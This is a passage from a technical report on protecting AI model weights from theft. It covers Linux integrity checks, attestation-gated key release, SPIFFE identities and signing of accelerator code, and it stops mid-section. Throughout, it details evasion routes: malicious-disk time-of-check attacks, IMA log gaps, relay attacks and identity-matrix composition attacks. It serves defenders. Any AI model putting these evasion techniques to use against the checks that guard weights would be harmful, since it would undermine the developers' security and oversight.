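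Two settings weaken this protection. One makes the kernel log a corrupted block but return the data anyway. The other saves time by verifying each data block only on its first read. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this second setting detects changes made while the machine was off but not changes made while it is running. Stricter settings restart or halt the machine when the kernel finds a corrupted block.

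### Measuring and refusing individual files

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) works on individual files, so it can cover those that don't fit into a read-only image. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM introduced it in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004), and Linux has included it since 2009. IMA has two roles, which administrators can turn on separately.

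In its measuring role, IMA extends measured boot to programs. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheats in Linux games, describes the sequence. When the kernel is about to load a program or shared library, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log, extends PCR 10 with it and lets the program run, whatever its hash. The first entry in the log combines PCRs 0 to 7, which ties the list of programs to the preceding boot.

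In the other role, called appraisal, the kernel checks a file against a hash or signature stored in the file's extended attributes, which are small pieces of data the file system keeps alongside it. If they don't match, the kernel denies access.

A stored hash is much weaker than a signature here. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA concepts*, the kernel checks the hash when something reads the file and updates it after something writes to the file. This catches someone who removed the disk and edited the file elsewhere, but an intruder who changes the file through the running system gets a new hash that matches. The kernel can't produce a new signature because it doesn't have the developer's signing key.

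Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* describes two copies of a standard networking command. The copy signed by Red Hat has a signature in its file attributes, while the one in the temporary directory has none. A policy that requires signatures can therefore refuse the unsigned copy even though both files contain the same code.

IMA's policy determines which files it refuses, and Bohling and colleagues list three policies that come with Linux. The first measures every program, library and kernel module, and any file that the administrator account reads. The second appraises those same files and refuses any that fail. The third, "secure_boot", appraises only the kernel, its modules and IMA's own policies, so an intruder's weight-copying program would still start.

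### fs-verity and Integrity Policy Enforcement

IMA has to read a whole file to compute its hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes an alternative that applies dm-verity's approach to individual files. The file system builds a hash tree for the file and makes the file read-only. The kernel then verifies the data against the tree as programs read it. fs-verity works on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems.

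A hash tree shows that a file hasn't changed since someone built the tree, but not that anyone approved the file. An intruder could build a tree for a malicious program, so a separate mechanism, such as IMA, must restrict which root hashes the system accepts.

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) can also refuse altered code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page explains that IPE relies on properties that can't change, rather than on a file's path or label, as many Linux access rules do. A rule might allow a program to run only if it comes from a dm-verity image whose root hash has a valid signature, or only if its fs-verity hash is on a list. An intruder can't get around such a rule by moving or renaming a malicious file. The same kind of rule can cover data. The documentation traces IPE to a design for a locked-down system in which certain critical data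 files would be unreadable unless they passed the policy.

| Mechanism | What it covers | When it checks | Blocks or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Boot loader and kernel | Before each stage starts | Blocks |
| Measured boot | Firmware, boot loader and kernel | Before each stage starts | Records |
| dm-verity | A whole read-only disk image | Each time a block comes off the disk | Blocks, unless someone sets it to log only |
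| fs-verity | Single read-only files | Each time part of the file comes off the disk | Blocks changed data but doesn't decide which files are acceptable |
| IMA measurement | Programs, libraries and other files in its policy | Usually at first use, and again if the kernel notices a change | Records |
| IMA appraisal | Files in its policy | Usually at first use, and again if the kernel notices a change | Blocks in "enforce" mode |
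| IPE | Programs, kernel modules and chosen data files | When something tries to run or load the file | Blocks, or records in a trial mode |

### Files that change between the check and the use

IMA's best-documented weakness is that it checks a file once and then treats it as unchanged. Bohling and colleagues simulated a malicious disk that returns the genuine program on the first read and an altered one afterwards. IMA hashes and approves the genuine copy. The kernel normally keeps that copy in memory, but if memory runs short, it discards parts of the program and later rereads them from the disk without another IMA check.

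In one test, a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory ran a 768 MiB program. The disk replaced all but 14 of the program's 201,216 memory pages, and IMA reported nothing unusual. The disk replaced none of a 64 MiB program when another process was using 1 MiB of memory, but about 64% of it when that process used 256 MiB. The disk could also replace all of a small program that ran, finished and ran again after the kernel had cleared its copy.

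Bohling and colleagues concede that these conditions are most common on small embedded devices. A server that loads model weights usually has a lot of memory, but very large files fill much of it, so the server may discard parts of other programs more often than its memory size suggests. The attacker needs control of the disk or its firmware, and might get it through the supply chain or a maintenance visit. That effort would be reasonable for a state agency but unlikely from most criminals.

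dm-verity and fs-verity prevent the attack because they verify each block again whenever the kernel reads it from the disk. Encrypting the disk with a method that detects changes works too, since a malicious disk without the key can't produce valid altered data.

The same kind of gap can occur much earlier. *Now You See It* (2019), a talk at the HITB conference, described a way to change a server's firmware after Intel's Boot Guard has checked its signature. The attack requires physical access to the chip that stores the firmware, so locked server rooms are part of the defence.

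### Gaps in IMA's log

Other weaknesses in IMA can be exploited without special hardware. In February 2025 Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, wrote to IMA's developers about tests with Keylime, an open-source tool that collects and checks TPM and IMA records from many machines. Users can set Keylime to ignore some directories, such as those for temporary files. IMA logs a program the first time it runs, but if the program is in an ignored directory, Keylime skips the entry. If somebody then moves the program elsewhere on the same file system and runs it again, IMA doesn't log it again until the next reboot, so Keylime has no new entry to check.

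Wang found a similar problem with updates. If a server has run a flawed program and then its fixed replacement, an intruder can restore and run the old version without creating a new log entry. IMA's developers agreed that they still lacked a good way to detect this. Wang also reported that when someone passes a script to an interpreter, IMA may log only the interpreter.

An operator can deal with much of this by ignoring as few directories as possible and restarting servers after security updates. Appraisal with signatures would block an unsigned program wherever it was, but it would not block the old version of a signed program.

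Some code never exists as a file. Bohling and colleagues mention two known gaps in IMA: code that a program reads from its input stream, and eBPF programs. Software can load these small programs into the running kernel, often to monitor network traffic. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program may also be able to put machine code directly into its memory. dm-verity, fs-verity and IPE don't catch this either, because they check data from a disk.

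A developer can restrict who may load eBPF programs and can stop ordinary programs from executing memory they have just written. The second restriction is harder to apply on a machine that holds model weights, because some machine-learning software compiles code while it runs and must then execute it.

### Altered memory and a compromised kernel

A measurement describes software as it was when it was loaded. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker with enough privileges could change code in memory afterwards. The TPM went on signing reports based on the original measurement, so the signatures were valid but the reports no longer described the running code.

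Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists the evidence the tool can check: boot records, IMA's log and the TPM's registers. None of these changes when someone alters a program in memory. For this reason, MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, puts the identity of an image and the state of the running system in separate layers. It further divides the running state into the kernel and ordinary programs.

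Checking the kernel's running state is possible but difficult, because much of a kernel's memory is supposed to change. *LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2013) describes a tool that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed with the US National Security Agency. The tool compares the kernel's important data structures with a model of how they should look, instead of searching for known malware. It can detect tampering with the kernel, but it can't show that the kernel has no exploitable flaws.

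Those flaws matter more than the gaps in IMA, because dm-verity, fs-verity, IMA and IPE all run inside the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can switch them off or falsify their results. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) assumes that nobody can modify the kernel after boot. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that extensions to IMA inherit the kernel's weaknesses.

After such an attack, only the record made before it remains trustworthy. The kernel can't erase PCR values, so if the intruder had to start a new program to attack the kernel and IMA measured that program first, the TPM still holds evidence of it. An attack through an approved program that was already running may leave no trace.

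One line of research moves the checks out of the kernel's reach. *PS-UIE* (2026) does this in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the computer that hosts them. Some of these machines have several privilege levels, and software at the highest level can protect memory from the Linux kernel below it. An earlier system, VMPL-KMI, used this to measure kernel modules as they loaded and to prevent later changes to their code. *PS-UIE* applies the idea to ordinary programs. An attacker would then need to compromise the small checking component as well as the kernel, but a flaw in an approved program could still expose any data that program can read.

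### What continuous checking costs

The checks take little time on a server. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested IMA by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that opens many files and runs many programs. IMA measured every program, and every file too because the job ran under the administrator account, yet the researchers noticed no slowdown.

When an unlisted script was run as a test, Keylime detected the violation in under a second, and the system had cut the server off from the network after about three seconds. In that time, an intruder could copy just under 4 GB at 10 gigabits per second, which is less than half a percent of a terabyte of weights. This is much better than waiting for a person to read an alert, but it would not help if the intruder needed only something small, such as a decryption key.

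False alarms are a more serious problem. Ruffin and colleagues studied Keylime in 2025 and found, according to a summary by Sasaki and colleagues, that unexpected operating system updates made genuine machines fail their checks. The remedy was to generate the list of acceptable hashes automatically as software changed. Ruffin and colleagues also identified five ways for an attacker to evade detection by IMA.

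Updates can trigger false alarms. Suppose 1,000 servers install an update that replaces 40 programs, and the list of expected hashes isn't updated until the next day. The checking system then reports up to 40,000 unknown programs, and a malicious one among them would be easy to overlook. If the system cuts off every server that fails, as in the 2019 experiment, the update takes down the whole service. After this happens once, operators may well set the system to only record violations.

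Generating the list automatically reduces the alarms but gives attackers another target, since anyone who can add a hash to the list can get a program accepted. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends preparing the list in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that is permanently disconnected from the internet, which is hard to reconcile with frequent updates.

### A fixed server image with no shell or package manager

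A developer can avoid most of these alarms by replacing a server's whole software image rather than updating individual programs. The build system produces one read-only image containing the kernel's modules, the accelerator drivers and the few programs the server needs. It computes the image's dm-verity root hash and puts it on the kernel's command line. The signing service then signs the kernel and the command line together.

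At startup, secure boot verifies that signature and the TPM records the measurements. The kernel opens the image through dm-verity, and an IPE policy allows programs to run only from images with a signed root hash. The server still needs a writable disk for logs and temporary files, but nothing on that disk can run as a program. The same rule applies to containers, so the developer must deliver each one as a signed read-only image.

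To update the server, the developer builds and signs a new image and restarts the machine with it. The checker then expects one new root hash instead of 40 new program hashes, and every server with the same image should report the same value. The old image still has a valid signature, so the machine also needs a minimum version number to stop an intruder from restoring it.

If the server's system image has no package manager, the tool that normally installs software, nobody has a legitimate reason to add a program to a running server, so any attempt is worth investigating. Leaving out the shell, which runs typed commands, makes it harder for an intruder to use the system's own tools against it. The image should leave out general-purpose interpreters for the same reason, although much AI software needs Python.

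Suppose an intruder with stolen credentials places a weight-copying program on such a server. IPE blocks the program if it is on the writable disk. The intruder could write it into the system image, but dm-verity would fail the read. Recomputing the hash tree changes the root hash, and changing the root hash on the command line invalidates the signature that secure boot checks. The intruder might get around secure boot with an old boot loader that has a known flaw, but this would leave a different value in the TPM, and the key service could withhold the key. The intruder's best remaining options are to exploit a flaw in the kernel or in a program that already reads the weights, so the developer still has to install security fixes quickly.

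The restrictions also affect engineers, who can't log in to a failing server and try out commands. They have to rely on logs or reproduce the fault on a test machine that holds no real weights. A developer might prepare a second signed image with debugging tools for emergencies. Its root hash would differ, so the key service could identify it and withhold the weights.

Settings that must differ between servers are usually kept outside the image. The documentation for Kairos, a project for building immutable Linux systems, explains how to add Keylime to an image so that Keylime can measure chosen files in the configuration directories or on the persistent part of the disk. On a machine that holds weights, those files deserve the same review as the code, as a job's flags do on Borg.

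## How a machine proves what it is running before it receives the weights

A TPM records an altered boot loader but doesn't stop it from running. The record has no effect unless another computer reads it and withholds something the server needs. On a server that runs an AI model, the obvious choice is the key that decrypts the weights.

### The server, the verifier and the key service

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, supply the usual vocabulary for this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force published their document in 2023 as RFC 9334. It is informational, not an internet standard, and it defines roles without fixing a protocol. One of its examples is a manufacturer that sends a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to devices that pass attestation. The roles apply to a developer's own servers as follows:

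| Role in RFC 9334 | Who fills it here | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that wants the weights | Evidence, meaning signed measurements of its software |
| Endorser | The manufacturer of the security chip | A certificate that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip |
| Reference value provider | The developer's build system, and vendors for their own firmware | The measurements that approved software should produce |
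| Verifier | A separate service | A signed result, after comparing the evidence with the approved values |
| Relying party | The key service | The decision to release or withhold the key |

Evidence differs between chip vendors, so it makes sense to have one service, the verifier, that can check all of it. The key service then only needs to check the verifier's signature and apply its own rules.

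The result can reach the key service in two ways. In the "passport model", the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it wherever needed, possibly several times. In the "background-check model", the server gives its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model puts less load on the verifier, but a server can keep presenting a good result after something on the server has changed. A server that loads weights only at startup makes few requests, so the verifier can probably handle a background check each time.

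A manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine but not who owns the server around it. An intruder could buy the same model of server, install a stolen copy of the developer's approved image and produce the correct measurements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest that owners run their own endorser, which vouches only for their own devices, or give the verifier a list of their devices' individual keys.

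### Replayed, forged and relayed evidence

An intruder could record a server's evidence on Monday, alter the boot loader on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again. To detect this, the verifier starts each exchange with a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. Monday's evidence contains the old nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

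The signature prevents forgery because the signing key never leaves the chip. An intruder who controls the operating system can write any hash into a message but can't sign it with that key. This protection also depends on keeping the key secret during manufacture, because anyone who copied it then could forge evidence for as long as verifiers trusted it.

A relay attack gets past both protections. The intruder's computer asks for the weights, receives a nonce and passes it to a genuine, approved server. The server is designed to answer such challenges, so it responds, and the intruder sends back its response. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the measurements are correct, but the measurements describe a different computer from the one making the request.

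The remedy is to tie the evidence to an encrypted channel. The approved server creates a temporary key pair and has the TPM sign, along with the registers, the value

H(nonce || temporary public key)

The key service uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. An intruder who relays the messages can't read the reply, because only the server has the matching private key. If the intruder substitutes another public key, the hash no longer matches.

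A TPM will sign whatever extra data the software on its server supplies, so an intruder's program on an approved server could have it sign the intruder's own public key. Only one trusted program should be able to request these signatures, and the key service must also check which program the temporary key belongs to.

A nonce proves that the TPM signed recently but not that anyone measured the software recently. Birkholz and colleagues add up two intervals to find the greatest possible age of a measurement:

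age = (time of the check − time the verifier sent the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

If the check takes two seconds and the server started 30 days ago, the boot measurements are 30 days and two seconds old. A rule that they must be less than a week old would force weekly restarts. The server itself reports how long ago it started, so the verifier has to trust the part of the server's software that reports this.

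Signed timestamps can replace nonces if the server has a clock that an intruder can't change, but many protected environments lack such a clock. A central service can instead broadcast a new number periodically, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts to a verifier can make old evidence look current. Nonces add little overhead beyond an extra exchange of messages.

### Identifying the program with SPIFFE and SPIRE

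An approved server may run a monitoring tool and a log collector as well as the program that serves the model. Boot measurements don't show which of them is requesting the key. SPIFFE is an open specification for service identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central SPIRE server, which signs the identities, and an agent on each machine, which hands them out:

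1. The agent starts and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it typically presents an identity document from Amazon, which the SPIRE server checks with Amazon. On a company's own hardware it might use a key in the machine's TPM.
2. The SPIRE server gives the agent an identity of its own and a list of the programs that may run on that machine. Each entry pairs an identity with the properties a program must have, called selectors.
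3. A program asks the agent for its identity over a local connection. The agent asks the kernel which process is at the other end, so it doesn't depend on what the program claims about itself.
4. The agent looks up that process's properties, such as its user account, or its namespace and service account in Kubernetes.
5. If the properties match an entry, the agent returns a short-lived certificate.

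The program can then identify itself to the key service much as a Borg job does with its certificate. The certificate's short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, but the thief could get the weights' key with one successful request, which takes only a moment.

The word "attestation" covers less here than it does for a TPM. Amazon's document identifies a virtual machine but contains no record of its boot measurements, and possession of a TPM key shows which chip is present without showing what its registers contain. A developer who wants a check of the boot state has to add one. Similarly, the certificate given to a program is only as informative as the selectors behind it:

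| Property that the policy requires | What can obtain the identity |
|---|---|
| A particular user account | Any program running under that account |
| A Kubernetes namespace and service account | Any container that the cluster starts with those labels |
| A file path | Whatever file is at that path |
| A SHA-256 hash | A process started from that exact file |
| A trusted signature on the container image | Any image with such a signature, including an old one |

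With the first three, an intruder who can start a program in the right place gets a genuine identity for it. The identity proves which code is running only if the policy checks the program's hash or image. Even then, the hash for a Python program may cover only the interpreter.

Hash checking is off by default in SPIRE's component for ordinary Unix processes. To use it, according to the component's documentation, *Agent plugin*, an administrator must let the agent find the calling program's path, which usually means running the agent with full privileges or under the same account as the program. A malicious program could overload the agent by making it hash very large files. Administrators can cap the file size, but an attacker could start many smaller programs instead.

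Some compatible products check containers. Teleport's agent identifies the image a program is running from, fetches the signatures for that exact image and sends them with the request for an identity. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* can make an identity conditional on the same kind of check, but customers have to turn that check on.

Many key services do less than this. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that in ordinary Kubernetes a program gets secrets by presenting its service account, and the service holding the secrets trusts the software that runs the cluster. Someone who took over that software could presumably start any program under the right account and collect the key. The company sells an alternative, but it describes the default fairly.

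Used alone, SPIRE has the opposite weakness, because its agent relies on the local kernel to identify programs, and an altered kernel could return false information about them. For model weights, the key service should therefore require both the boot evidence and the program's identity.

### One release of a key

Suppose a developer stores a model's encrypted weights and wants a newly restarted server to load them at 9:00. In the earlier boot example, a normal start left the value P3 in the TPM's register.

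**Approved state.** When the developer released the current server image, its build system calculated P3 in advance. Two engineers approved the value, and the verifier added it to its list. The verifier also holds this server's TPM key, and the SPIRE policy contains the hash of the weight-serving program.

The program starts, gets its certificate from the local agent and creates a temporary key pair. It then asks the key service for the key that decrypts the weights, and the service replies with a nonce. The program signs its request with its certificate's private key. This signature ties the temporary public key to this program and not to the log collector running on the same machine.

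The TPM signs the registers, the nonce and the temporary public key. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that nobody has used the nonce before, recalculates the register from the boot log and finds P3 on its list. It returns a signed result valid for five minutes.

**Release.** The key service checks the result and the program's certificate against its policy for this model. If both meet the policy, the service encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with the temporary public key, records the release and sends the encrypted key to the program. The program decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerators. In a careful design, the accelerators have already supplied their own evidence.

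The permission expires after an hour, so shortly before 10:00 the program must either repeat the exchange with a new nonce or stop serving and erase the key.

Suppose an intruder altered the boot loader. As in the earlier example, the register ends at a value other than P3. The server is still the right one, the nonce is fresh, the TPM's signature is genuine and the program may even have a valid certificate. But the register's value isn't on the list, so the verifier returns a failure and the key service doesn't send the key, which leaves the running server with only encrypted weights.

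Editing the boot log doesn't help, because the log must still match the signed register. Replaying yesterday's evidence fails because it contains the wrong nonce. Relaying the challenge to an approved server fails because only that server can decrypt the resulting key. The restart also cleared yesterday's copy of the key from memory. A legitimate firmware update would fail in the same way if nobody had added it to the list.

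### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and confidential inference

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Here the secret belongs to the user, and the phone is the relying party. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's attested software appears in a public transparency log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can decrypt it. Apple also promised to publish the software images for researchers to inspect, and it left out the remote shell that administrators would normally use.

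Apple still decides which software to approve, but it can't approve a special version for one user's requests without leaving an entry in a public log. An AI developer protecting its own weights could record each approved server image in an internal log, just as it can log signatures.

In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design that keeps both users' prompts and the model's weights encrypted until they reach an attested environment. That environment receives the decryption keys only after its evidence passes verification. The work sets out principles and risks, so it isn't evidence that any developer's production servers already load weights this way.

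### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (hardware-protected environments that hide data from a machine's operator), released an open specification for protecting model weights on other people's machines. Some customers want to run a leading model on infrastructure they control, which leaves the developer with little besides a contract to protect the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that the specification "protects the model from the customer".

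The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the required hardware evidence and the approved measurements of the serving software. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign it. The key service must have a trusted manifest specified in advance. Otherwise a customer could write a manifest that approves altered software, sign it with newly made keys and submit it with the request. The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Siddique, describes the same sequence of nonce, evidence and temporary public key as the example above.

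Siddique ran the public example with an approved measurement and then with a changed one. The key service released the key for the approved measurement and refused the changed one, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". However, the example used a placeholder key and synthetic evidence generated by software, and Pogorelec reports that both sides of the exchange run inside one ordinary Python process. The example therefore shows only that the program correctly checks a measurement against a list. It doesn't test whether real hardware keeps the key secret, or whether the encrypted reply prevents a relay attack.

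The accompanying test suite has the same limit. All 91 tests pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on accelerators. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company that wrote the specification, and running the exchange successfully on real hardware doesn't test it against an attacker.

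### Who sets the approved values

The security of the exchange depends on the list of approved values. Someone who can add one hash to it can get the weights' key onto a server running any software, without forging a signature. Changes to the list therefore need at least as much protection as changes to the code, and the verifier should accept a value only if it traces back to a reviewed build. Independent builders can help, since each can calculate the expected measurement from the source.

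A developer can't calculate every value itself. The firmware on the motherboard and the accelerators comes from vendors, often without source code, so the developer must rely on the vendors to say which hashes are genuine. Vendors also lack a settled way to publish these hashes. A shared format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

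An approved measurement also doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved serving program has a function that exports the weights, attestation will identify the program correctly and the key service will send it the key. Siddique makes this point about his own specification.

### If an intruder controls the verifier

An intruder who takes over the verifier can sign a passing result for any server. The key service would accept it, because it relies on the verifier to examine the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier itself pass attestation before anyone accepts its results. The key service would then need its own small verifier to check the main one. This is practical because the small verifier would have to recognize only one approved image.

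Taking over the key service is worse still, because the service holds the keys and can skip the check. It should count as a weight-holding machine even if it never stores weights, and its software needs the same review, signing and measured boot as the servers it supplies with keys.

The verifier and the key service also have to start before anything else can, so after a site-wide power failure there would be no working service to attest them. A developer might have several people unlock the first service with keys kept offline. They should practise this, because if the recovery procedure is untested, someone is likely to switch the checks off.

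Even an honest verifier can accept a forged attestation. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has physically extracted the chip's key.

### What happens after release

Once a program has the key, the key service can refuse to renew its permission but can't take the key back. The manifest specification requires software whose permission has lapsed to stop serving and erase the key. Approved software will do this, but it may not if an intruder has taken it over since the last check. Siddique also concedes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is clear.

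Expiry is also slow compared with theft. At the earlier rate of 13 minutes per terabyte, an intruder who takes over the program just after an hourly renewal could copy a terabyte of weights four times before the next one. Renewing every five minutes would limit the intruder to a little over a third of the file, but only if the new evidence revealed the intrusion. Boot measurements wouldn't reveal it, because the server hasn't restarted. Slowing the copying is more promising, and Anthropic limits outbound traffic from the environments that hold its weights for this reason.

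Short-lived permissions are more useful for withdrawing approval. If a developer finds a flaw in a server image, it can remove that image's value from the list, and every server that runs the image and follows the protocol will stop within the hour.

### Updating thousands of servers

Such a withdrawal could also take the service down. Suppose a developer has 5,000 servers and can restart 100 an hour with a new image. The update takes 50 hours, and the verifier has to accept both the old value and the new one throughout. If the old image has a serious flaw, a server running it can still get the key during those two days, which gives an intruder more time to exploit it. If the developer removes the old value at the start, almost all the servers lose their permission within an hour. For an urgent flaw, the sensible course is between these two, with the developer restarting servers faster and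 accepting less capacity for a while.

The number of acceptable values can also grow quickly. If the servers use three versions of the firmware, two boot loaders and four kernels, the register in the boot example can end at any of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 approved values. The verifier could instead check each entry in the boot log separately, which requires only 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 hashes. The shorter list is easier to maintain, but checking entries separately accepts combinations that nobody has tested, such as a new kernel with a boot loader that was due for removal. Giving every server the same image keeps both numbers small.

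The verifier has to stay available throughout, because a restarted server can't load the weights without it. Running several copies in different places helps with ordinary failures, but not if an engineer sends every copy the same faulty list, so it's safer for a developer to try a new list on a few servers first.

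## Checking the code that runs on AI accelerators

The checks described so far protect the host, meaning the server's main processor and its operating system. But once the key service has released the key, the weights are in the accelerators' own memory, and the programs that read them there aren't Linux programs. To multiply two matrices, for example, the host sends the accelerator a small program that does only that. Programmers call this program a kernel, or more clearly a "GPU kernel", since it is unrelated to the Linux kernel. GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common accelerators.

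dm-verity and IPE check files that the host's processor reads or runs, so they don't check what a GPU kernel does. An intruder who takes over an approved weight-serving program could have the accelerator run a GPU kernel that copies weights into memory the host can read. No new program would start on the host.

### From a line of Python to a running GPU kernel

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2024) describes how a short Python function multiplies two matrices on a Huawei accelerator. PyTorch passes the request to Huawei's software on the host, which copies the compiled multiplication kernel and the matrices into the accelerator's memory. The host then queues three tasks, which the accelerator runs in order: copy the matrices in, run the kernel and copy the result out. The second task contains the address of the kernel's first instruction.

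The compiled kernel may not exist until the program is running. In PyTorch's "eager" mode, Huawei's software compiles and runs each operation as the Python program reaches it, while in graph mode it compiles the whole model first. On NVIDIA hardware, PyTorch's compiler can generate new kernels in the Triton language, which further compilers turn into instructions for one type of chip. The final code can depend on the size of the matrices and, as with XLA, on which of several versions ran fastest in a quick test.

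A developer could check a signature at several points along this route:

| Stage | What the check could cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Python source | Reviewed model code in the signed server image | Changes during compilation |
| Compilation on the server | The compiler, which is also in the image | A harmful kernel that an intruder compiles with the same compiler |
| Loading | The compiled kernel, if the host's driver checks it | Anything, if the intruder controls the driver |
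| Start on the accelerator | The exact instructions about to run, if the accelerator's firmware checks them | Approved kernels that run in a harmful order or on the wrong data |

A check on the accelerator is the strongest because it still works after an intruder takes over the host. It requires kernels to be signed before they run. A server could sign the kernels it has just compiled, but an intruder on that server could then use its signing key. The developer would do better to compile and sign kernels for every expected matrix size in advance, in its build pipeline. A matrix of any other size would then need padding to one of those sizes, or a slower general-purpose kernel.

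### What NVIDIA's accelerators protect

NVIDIA's accelerators check their firmware but not whether the developer has approved a GPU kernel. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the company's "confidential computing" mode for two generations of accelerator. It has four main parts:

- **Signed firmware.** The accelerator starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
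- **Device attestation.** The accelerator signs measurements of its firmware and settings, much as a TPM does for a server, and a verifier compares them with NVIDIA's list of correct values.
- **Isolated memory.** The accelerator blocks the host from a protected region of its memory, where the decrypted weights and GPU kernels are.
- **Encrypted transfer.** The sender encrypts data and leaves it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. Some Blackwell systems can encrypt the connection directly instead.

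Traffic between accelerators also matters, because a large model doesn't fit on one. Eight-accelerator Hopper servers leave this traffic unencrypted even in the protected mode, while Blackwell encrypts it.

The mode reduces speed only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In the company's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%.

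Independent researchers have examined the older Hopper design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) made about 4.2 million attempts to read an H100's control registers from the host. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposure matters.

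Gu and colleagues also found that the host could see and change some of the information that coordinates commands, although the commands' contents were encrypted. A malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. The researchers didn't use this to steal data. They couldn't determine how well NVIDIA protects GPU kernels and weights in transit, because the software that handles the transfer is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

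After attestation, a customer's existing GPU kernels run unchanged. The accelerator will also run an intruder's kernel if it arrives through the protected connection, because the connection's keys verify where a command came from but not whether anyone reviewed it.

### What still depends on the host processor

On Hopper and Blackwell, the protected connection links the accelerator to a confidential virtual machine on the host. NVIDIA requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV to protect that machine's memory. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the accelerator, and it can also configure the accelerator. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection. The design helps against a malicious administrator outside the virtual machine, but much less against an intruder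 who exploits a flaw in the weight-serving program inside it.

NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, still depends on the host processor, but NVIDIA now makes that processor too. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection across a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA's Dion Harris attributed this to the Vera processor's own confidential computing feature. A developer then has one fewer chipmaker to trust, but a flaw in the host processor could still expose the weights.

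The draft SL5 Standard calls for accelerators to be more independent of the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even a host with full privileges can't override it. They also require signatures on "all code executing on AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves, including operator binaries". Operator binaries are compiled GPU kernels, so signing the firmware alone would not be enough. They judge that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification rely on the host. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and advise developers to approach chipmakers now because such features take years to build.

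### Approved operations that leak data together

Signing every GPU kernel does not prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an intruder combines permitted operations to get data out. For example, a model layer multiplies its weights by an input. If the input is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the product is the weights. A routine copy operation could then return that product to the host as if it were an ordinary result. Both operations would have valid signatures and work as intended.

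Dhar and colleagues describe an even simpler attack. The host normally specifies where the accelerator should put its results, so a malicious host could specify the location of the weights, and the accelerator would send back the weights as if they were results.

The SL5 draft suggests two defences. One is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order. The other is to allow only fused kernels, which combine several operations into one program, after someone has verified that they can't leak data alone or in combination. A fused kernel can handle intermediate values internally, so an intruder has fewer places to redirect them. Fusing operations may also reduce the slowdown from NVIDIA's protected mode, which affects small pieces of work the most.

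According to the draft, fused kernels don't require the chipmaker's cooperation but may complicate the developer's software. Without that cooperation, though, software on the host would still have to refuse all other kernels, and an intruder might control that software.

Both defences are better suited to serving a finished model to users than to research. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need the intermediate values that a fused kernel hides, and they change the order of operations from one experiment to the next. The draft lists as an open question whether the two defences are feasible for training, fine-tuning and this kind of research.

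### How Ascend-CC checks the order of operations

Ascend-CC is a working prototype of the first defence, from researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich. They modified the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A so that the accelerator doesn't have to trust the host at all. A request goes as follows:

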